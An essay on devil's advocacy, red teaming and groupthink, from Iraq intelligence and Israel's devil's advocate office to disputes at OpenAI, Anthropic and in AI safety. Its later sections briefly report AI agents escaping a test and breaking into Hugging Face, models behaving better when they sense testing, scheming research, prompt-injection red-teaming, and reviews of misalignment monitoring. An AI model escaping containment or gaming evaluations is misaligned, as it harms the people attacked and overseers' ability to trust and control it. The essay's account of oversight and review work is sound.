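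The advocate first sets out the main judgement, with its assumptions and evidence. The CIA believed that the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for a bomb, and that Iraq must therefore be restarting its nuclear programme. Its analysts pointed to the tubes' alloy, dimensions, cost and very tight manufacturing tolerances, which all seemed to exceed what a conventional weapon needs. Army specialists in such weapons agreed that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets.

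Next, the advocate picks out the assumptions that look weakest. One was that nobody would order such precise tubes for an ordinary rocket. All the agencies also agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, and many analysts took this as evidence that Iraq *intended* to use them that way, a second assumption that was easier to overlook.

The third step is to check the information for doubtful sources, gaps and possible deception. The gaps were large, since the CIA acknowledged having very little other information about Iraq's weapons programmes. As for deception, the CIA suggested after the estimate came out that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi cover story. An advocate could reply that if analysts treat every sign of rockets as a trick, no evidence could count against the centrifuge explanation.

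The advocate then gathers whatever supports a contrary view. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, considered the tubes badly suited to centrifuges and thought they were more likely meant for Iraq's 81-millimetre rockets. The International Atomic Energy Agency agreed.

The last two steps are to build the strongest rival case and present it in full. In this example, the rival case would be that Iraq wanted the tubes for a rocket it already made, and that its engineers had asked for more precision than they needed. This turned out to be about right. Investigators learned after the war that the engineers had no time to find out why the rockets scattered and had tightened the specifications in the hope of making them more accurate. They also learned that some engineers had wanted to look effective to their superiors. An advocate in 2002 could not have known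 this, but he could have asked whether a badly managed arms programme might over-specify its parts.

Such an exercise can leave analysts more confident, show them where they need to do more work, or reveal flaws serious enough to change the judgement. The tubes evidence needed at least a heavy caveat. But the Department of Energy had already made much of this case, and the estimate recorded its dissent. The CIA also told senior policymakers that the agencies disagreed. Even so, the department concluded from other evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A devil's advocate who challenged only the tubes evidence could have won the argument without changing that conclusion. To change it, he would have had to challenge the broader belief that Iraq was hiding something.

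### Team B, the Red Cell and the handbooks

The CIA manual describes two other techniques that resemble devil's advocacy but serve different purposes. In Team A/Team B, separate groups each argue for one of two views already held within the organisation, and others compare the two cases. In red team analysis, people try to reason as an adversary would, given the adversary's culture, information and fears. A red team studying the tubes might have played Iraqi officials trying to get rockets made despite sanctions and pressure from a demanding boss.

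The name Team B comes from an experiment in 1976, when panels of outsiders challenged the CIA's analysts on Soviet strategic forces. The panels on air defence and missile accuracy worked constructively and without publicity. A third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined the much vaguer topic of Soviet objectives and wrote a polemic against the analysts, which soon leaked and was used by opponents of détente. A challenge group can evidently have a fixed view of its own. A presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence failure concluded in 2005 that such groups "must be licensed to be troublesome", but should not simply take a harder line than everyone else.

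The CIA's best-known permanent red team is the Red Cell. George Tenet, then the director, ordered its creation two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It has a wider brief than a devil's advocate because its members need not attack a particular assessment. They write short, speculative memos meant to provoke thought. In one, which WikiLeaks published in 2010, they considered what would follow if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. The Red Cell was already a year old when the agencies issued the Iraq estimate, so the CIA already had people whose job was to think differently.

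The US Army has tried to make red teaming part of ordinary staff work. The *Red Team Handbook* (2012) of the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies defines red teaming as a function for avoiding "groupthink, mirror imaging, cultural missteps, and tunnel vision". Mirror imaging means assuming that foreigners reason as one does. Members of an Army red team serve on a commander's staff. They question planning assumptions, look for weaknesses on both sides and try to foresee how allies and enemies will see an operation. They normally offer their advice quietly, but if the staff dismisses a point critical to the mission, they must take it to the commander. The university's instructors revised the handbook nearly every year after 2006, partly because some of its techniques had not proved useful in the field.

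In a premortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein, planners suppose that their plan has already failed and explain how. Everyone has to find fault, so nobody has to be the only critic.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2013 guide to red teaming sets out three phases: diagnosing the problem and the quality of the evidence, generating alternatives, and challenging the proposed solution. The 2021 edition devotes more space to quick exercises that individuals and small teams can do without a formal red team. These exercises require fewer resources, but people who check their own plans lose the independence of an outside team.

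Micah Zenko interviewed more than 200 people for his book *Red Team* (2015) and concluded that a red team's success depends heavily on the person in charge, who must want the team, give it resources and be willing to act on bad news. Its members should be independent of the people they criticise but know the organisation well enough to be useful. They need tact as well as scepticism, and they should vary their methods, because colleagues learn to discount a predictable critic. Zenko also warned against red teaming too often, because it disrupts work and wears people down.

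One of Zenko's cases is Millennium Challenge, a large American war game held in 2002. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general playing the enemy commander, sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. Zenko's conditions are sensible, but they come from interviews and case histories, and people tend to remember a red team as good when events proved it right.

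### What the experiments measured

Management researchers began by comparing devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, a debate between two opposed plans. In a typical study of devil's advocacy, half of a group makes a recommendation and lists its assumptions, and the other half criticizes it without having to propose anything better. In dialectical inquiry, the second half reverses the assumptions and builds a rival plan from them. Both halves then argue until they agree on which assumptions to keep. The CIA's procedure falls between the two because it requires a full rival case, so results for either method apply to it only loosely.

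In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with ordinary consensus-seeking, using groups of business students. Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of groups using either method more highly than those of the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy did. However, the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to accept the decision and keener to keep working together, which matters when the same people must carry out the plan.

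In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments. Devil's advocacy did better than giving people an expert's recommendation, while dialectical inquiry showed no clear advantage over it. On this evidence, appointing a critic is better than having none, at least on written business problems where nobody's career is at stake.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth questioned whether an assigned critic could replace a real one. In studies she and her colleagues published in 2001, a person who sincerely held a minority view prompted more original thinking and better solutions than a devil's advocate did, even when the others knew that the advocate agreed with the position she was arguing. Devil's advocates also led people to think of more arguments for their original view, which may have been because hearing a ritual objection made them feel they had considered the other side. However,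 the studies measured the ideas people came up with, and having more ideas does not necessarily lead a group to choose a better one.

In a 2002 experiment, Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey tested whether groups looked mainly for information that supported their preference. They put 201 employees and managers in groups of three, some whose members all favoured the same option beforehand and others whose members disagreed. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement reduced the bias more than devil's advocacy did, apparently because it made people less confident. A less biased search gives a group a better chance of noticing a mistake, but the researchers did not test whether the group would then decide correctly.

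In a 2006 experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a choice among four job candidates, with the facts divided among the members as a hidden profile. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate almost never found the right one. Groups that disagreed did better even when every member was initially wrong, and better still when one member already favoured the best candidate. The groups that disagreed also discussed the facts more thoroughly and with less bias. This is the strongest evidence that dissent improves decisions, but the disagreement was genuine, and none of the groups had a devil's advocate.

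A leader can use this finding by choosing people who already disagree. If nobody does, an assigned critic may be the only one available. Nemeth's comparison is also somewhat unfair to devil's advocates, because her sincere dissenters spoke up, whereas Schlesinger did not speak up about the Bay of Pigs. The formal role could give someone like him an excuse to speak when he would probably otherwise stay silent. These experiments did not test devil's advocacy on people afraid of their boss.

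### Evidence from intelligence agencies

Artner, Girven and Bruce's RAND study, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that none of the agencies it examined routinely measured how these techniques affected the quality of analysis. Almost all the managers and analysts interviewed said that many analysts considered the techniques too slow, especially under short deadlines. In a pilot review of a small sample of intelligence publications, the minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes. The study did not establish that these publications were more accurate, and better analysts may have been more willing to use the techniques.

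The earlier experiments that Artner and colleagues collected gave mixed results. In a 2000 study, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one trial and had little effect in another. A 2004 experiment tested the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which people list every plausible explanation and look for evidence against each. The method reduced bias only among participants with no professional background in intelligence.

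Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested that technique again in 2019, randomly assigning 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. Those who used it skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and there were signs that it might make judgements less consistent and less accurate. The premortem has some support from a 2010 experiment in which Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism did. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but the experiment did not show that people ended up with better plans.

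Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023 was the kind of event Israel's devil's advocate office was created to prevent. Before the attack, Israeli intelligence believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet in Gaza. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the head of the office argued against this view four times in the last weeks of September. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering. He made this case in papers sent to senior military and political decision-makers on the 21st and 26th, and at two intelligence meetings.

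He described these warnings in a letter after the attack, and he had predicted a confrontation rather than a mass invasion. Even so, the system worked roughly as Kuperwasser had described, producing an opposing view and delivering it to the people in charge. Hanauer and Connell of IDA, an American defence research institute, wrote in 2024 that Israeli leaders had also received, and rejected, intelligence from several sources that Hamas was preparing a large attack.

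An official contrarian is easy to ignore because his job is to disagree. If he objects to every assessment, his objections give readers little evidence that any particular one is wrong. Readers may also have trouble telling whether he believes what he has written. The office's low standing made him even easier to ignore. All Israel News' *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures* reports that the office had shrunk to two officers, who could review only the research division's assessments.

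Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, counts groupthink among the patterns of 1973 that returned in 2023. But the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, whom he quotes, says that in 1973 many people inside military intelligence (Aman) warned of the danger and its chief, Eli Zeira, ignored them. In 2023 most of the directorate was wrong, which Bar-Joseph calls "intolerable conformity". If he is right, Israel created its devil's advocate office in response to a failure in which many people had dissented. Aman is now enlarging the office, extending its authority to all of the directorate's units and promoting its head to brigadier general. These changes should make the office's warnings harder to overlook, but commanders can still read them and disagree.

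## Worries about groupthink at AI companies and in the AI safety community

Several critics have applied the word "groupthink" to people who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Others have applied it to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that supplies much of the field's money. Former employees and reporters who have described internal disputes at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, mostly do not use the word, so OpenAI serves here only as a test of Janis's idea. It is a tempting test because nearly all of the company's staff took the same side within a few days in 2023.

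### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory, and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled its business. On 17 November the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but gave no details. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter warning that they might leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, unless Altman returned and the directors resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to remove Altman. Altman returned after five days, and most of the old board left.

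Many employees may simply have thought the board was wrong. They had watched the company succeed under Altman, and the directors gave them almost no contrary evidence. People can reach the same conclusion from the same one-sided evidence without group pressure. Loyalty probably played a part too, which raises the question Raven put to Janis about Nixon's men, whether devotion to a boss counts as cohesion.

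Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published in June 2024, points out that employees held shares that could be worth millions of dollars if OpenAI behaved like an ordinary start-up. Microsoft had also offered to hire them, so they risked little by threatening to quit.

Peer pressure is the explanation closest to what people usually mean by groupthink. Employees signed by name, and once several hundred had signed, anyone who held out risked being isolated from colleagues. Late signers may also have taken the earlier signatures as evidence that signing was right, as in an information cascade.

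If employees signed mainly for money, those with few shares should have been slower to sign. If they signed because of pressure, Altman would have had less support in a secret ballot. Nobody held one, so the letter shows how many people were willing to sign but not how many agreed with it. Even Sutskever's signature is ambiguous, since he could have changed his mind about Altman or merely feared that the company would collapse.

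The four directors who voted to remove Altman were closer to the small groups that Janis studied than 700 employees were. They deliberated in secret and evidently had no workable plan for a staff revolt. Janis listed a lack of contingency planning among the defects of groupthink decisions. But a board can't easily consult widely about dismissing its own chief executive, and poor planning has many causes.

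### Dissent since 2023

Sutskever left in May 2024, as did Jan Leike, who had led the team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In June, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind called in an open letter for a "right to warn" the public about AI's dangers. They said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from describing their concerns. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage the company. After a press report, it was dropping some of the harsher terms, and it also set up an anonymous hotline. Platformer noted how little the signatories disclosed. The one specific complaint came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, who told the New York Times that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Whether or not that complaint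 was justified, people who want to speak but fear the legal consequences have not internalized the group's view.

In July 2026 a much larger group, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing progress. Of the signatories, 394 worked at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter that the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after the company dismissed them that autumn.

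OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed the petition, as did Dario Amodei, the chief executive of its rival Anthropic, so it was not a revolt against management. Both companies endorsed it publicly, as the Chinese technology site Huxiu reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg publicly opposed it, but the company's chief scientist signed. People who announce that their work may get out of control show little sign of an illusion of invulnerability. They said they kept working because of competition, since no company wants to slow down alone. Someone in that position can see a danger clearly and still carry on, so groupthink theory adds little here.

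OpenAI dismissed the three researchers at the start of October. It alleged that they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*. The researchers deny leaking to the press and say they followed the working norms of the time.

Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact with METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR was investigating how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Korbak says the company was still writing the relevant policies as he worked. Mikita Balesni was trying to get companies to agree to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what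 he shared. Jasmine Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident, through access she had already asked IT staff to remove, and reported it within minutes.

An outsider cannot tell whether the three broke the rules, but their claim about the effect on colleagues matters more for groupthink. Korbak and colleagues wrote that people at OpenAI were now afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a month earlier. If so, people there may start keeping their doubts to themselves, which Janis would have called compliance. The three have an obvious interest in describing their dismissal this way. But they also say that they could disagree openly until then, and former employees with a grievance had little reason to flatter the company.

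Other evidence suggests they were right about the earlier openness. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized in public. Staff also say they helped move the company from resisting state regulation to supporting some of it. Scarce researchers whom any rival would hire risk less by annoying their bosses than Kennedy's advisers did. At Anthropic, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned and attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns.

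Executives do not always give way. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October because he thought the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, where layers of backup keep one mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). NV's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* summarizes a November report by the news site Axios, based on more than 20 interviews about OpenAI and Anthropic, which found that researchers and executives were divided over how fast to go and whether people could stay in control.

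Open disagreement, which management sometimes overrules and sometimes accepts, best explains this record. Fear of speaking up explains part of it, and a larger part in 2024 and perhaps again after the dismissals. Neither is close to the internalization Janis had in mind.

Both sides of these disputes tend to believe that a careful company does more good by staying at the front of the race than by leaving the front to others, so this belief may still go unchallenged. Amodei defends it in a long reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He argues that a responsible company can raise standards across the industry, and that it has much more influence if its own models are among the best. The belief is convenient for people who want to build such models, and it looks a little like one of Janis's symptoms, faith in the group's own morality. Still, people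 who reject it have good reason to leave these companies or never join them, so it would be common among the remaining staff even if nobody had suppressed a doubt. Amodei also argued for it openly, and said that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size did not get harsh criticism almost every day.

### Effective altruism and AI safety

Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In 2020 the researcher Zoe Cremer drew on five years' experience of the movement to warn that its members agreed too much to notice their own mistakes. They liked to recruit people who were "value-aligned", a term she could find no clear definition for. She thought that in practice it meant sharing a whole outlook, including the same blogs and leisure interests.

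She described how this could weaken the movement's ability to correct itself. People who agree work together quickly, so a movement devoted to efficiency prefers them. Its leaders hire and fund people who think as they do, and these people move among the same few organisations. Members prize intelligence, so someone puzzled by a leader's decision may keep quiet for fear of looking slow. People who do not fit in leave or never join. Members still welcome small criticisms, which reassure them that the movement is open-minded, but fewer and fewer of them would question its basic assumptions.

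Cremer supported this with surveys of the movement's ethical views. In 2014 and 2015, 69 per cent of respondents favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. The figure was 64 per cent in 2017 and 81 per cent in 2019. In another survey, 23 per cent of philosophers leaned towards consequentialism. She mentioned groupthink as one possible cause, along with self-selection and a shared reading list, and acknowledged that the consequentialists might be right.

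Self-selection seems the most likely explanation, since a movement that asks people to maximize the good they do will attract consequentialists. The rise to 81 per cent is more interesting because dissenters may have left or members may have converted, but it could also reflect who chose to answer each survey. Cremer acknowledged that her data were sparse and called for better measurements. She had more direct evidence of suppressed dissent from members who told her they shared her worries but feared losing respect or funding if they said so.

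In January 2023, about ten anonymous members of the effective altruism movement made a similar case at much greater length in *Doing EA Better*. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, had collapsed two months earlier. *Doing EA Better* called effective altruism "susceptible to groupthink" and listed many other faults. It credited the movement with welcoming what it called shallow critiques, such as a proposal to rate some programme 12 per cent higher, but said that deep critiques, which challenge basic methods or prominent people, were received much more coldly.

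Their best example comes from a contest in which the movement invited people to red-team its ideas. One entrant warned about the conflicts of interest in taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. The entrant used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career, and won nothing. The contributors also report that senior figures tried to stop Cremer and Luke Kemp from publishing a paper that criticized some of the movement's thinking about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), mainly because these figures feared offending funders.

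If these accounts are accurate, members have been keeping quiet to protect their income. The contributors had each reached most of their criticisms alone and then discovered in private conversation that others agreed, the pattern Schanck described in 1932. They had not internalized an orthodoxy. They also took the failure to foresee FTX's collapse as a sign of collective blindness, but that is weaker evidence, because professional investors with no ties to the movement missed the fraud too.

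The charge against AI safety overlaps with this one because the two communities share money and people. Transformer's 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who live, work and go out with one another in a few districts of London and the San Francisco Bay Area. The charity Coefficient Giving, which is closely tied to effective altruism, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, so this criticism came from within the community. The article warns of a bubble "where groupthink may be mistaken for truth" and a few ideas dominate the research.

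Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of an AI model are doing. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it misguided and blamed the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Some university researchers complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods because they ignored mainstream conferences. When David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at those conferences, one replied, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

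Christopher Summerfield and colleagues used the word "groupthink" in a 2025 paper about research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. They compared this research with attempts half a century ago to teach apes language, when hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour. They argued that a small, close-knit set of researchers who already expect AI to be dangerous may likewise over-interpret ambiguous behaviour.

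One defence of insularity is that it is faster than formal publication. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, which at the forefront of AI is like three years elsewhere. People who know one another can check an idea with a quick message, though they may all have the same blind spot.

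### Whether members really agree

People can agree because they have seen the same good evidence. The warning about over-interpreting AI behaviour was reasonable in 2025, but the following year OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents. These incidents make it harder to dismiss the field's central worry as a product of groupthink, though they do not show that every claim about scheming was right.

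AI safety researchers may also agree less than they appear to. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024, asking them to give their own views without deferring to others. He found more opposition to the standard positions than he had expected. Seven experts accepted, to some degree, the usual story of catastrophe, in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control, while two explicitly rejected it. Others did not address it directly, and some were more worried about people gradually losing power or about institutions collapsing. They also disagreed about whether the first AI to match people at nearly all mental work would resemble the language models of the time.

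McLean chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, so his sample probably overstates the disagreement. It included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest and most pessimistic organisations in the field, and everybody in it took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The interviews are evidence against uniform belief in the community, but when he asked what mistakes the community had made, insularity and a lack of independent thought were among the most common themes.

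The volume of internal criticism is harder to interpret. Effective altruism has held a contest for criticism of its own ideas, which few movements do, and critics have published many of their complaints on its forum. This would be surprising in a group that could not tolerate dissent. But *Doing EA Better* suggests that the easy criticisms are those that lose nobody a grant or a job. Its distinction between these and "deep" criticisms is useful so long as critics do not call every rejected argument "deep", since funders sometimes turn down a proposal because it is bad.

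There is stronger evidence that these communities are insulated and their members have similar backgrounds, two of Janis's antecedents of groupthink, than that these conditions lead to concurrence-seeking. Most of the evidence on why members stay silent suggests that they are worried about their careers and funding, so anonymous reviewing or a wider range of funders would probably help more than another devil's advocate.

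### Testing models and testing arguments

AI companies mostly use "red-teaming" in a narrower sense than armies and intelligence agencies do. Testers try to make a model misbehave, perhaps by disguising a request for help with a weapon or by hiding instructions in a web page that the model will read, and developers then try to fix the faults they find. Safety tests of this general kind can change a decision. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called Astra in autumn 2026 after it failed the company's own tests.

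Such testers, however, look for faults in the model rather than in the company's reasoning. They do not usually ask whether the company has chosen the right tests or should be building the model at all. Models can also recognize when someone is testing them and behave better than they otherwise would, so even a good result needs interpretation. A team that shares an optimistic assumption could misread such a result even if the testers did their job well.

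Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes an argument that critics can challenge. Part of it concerns misalignment, in which an AI system acts on goals that its developers did not intend. Anthropic claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm, and it concludes that the risk is low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

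Three METR researchers examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

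The reviewers accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. A good devil's advocate would make the same kind of challenge, but the reviewers believed their objections. The quality of that support will matter more with each new model, because a reassurance that depends on limited abilities will stop holding as those abilities grow.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could find weak reasoning but not facts that the company had missed. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. METR changed only minor points after hearing the company's comments.

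METR had much more access for two November assessments of the use of AI to speed up AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. The extra access came with limits on what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the basis for METR's conclusions on trust.

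How far they should do so depends partly on METR's independence, which was one of Zenko's conditions for a useful red team. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers flatly that it is not. He points out that METR has about 35 employees, gets free use of AI models from the companies it evaluates, and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges is writing a polemic, and his suggestion that METR's staff would go easy on their friends fits poorly with what they published in October. But friends can sharply criticize each other's reasoning and still share its premises.

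That matters more in a field with few agreed measurements. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because they do not yet make standardized claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Until someone does, a company and its reviewers have to rely heavily on judgement, and reviewers from outside their shared circle would be more likely to notice what both take for granted.
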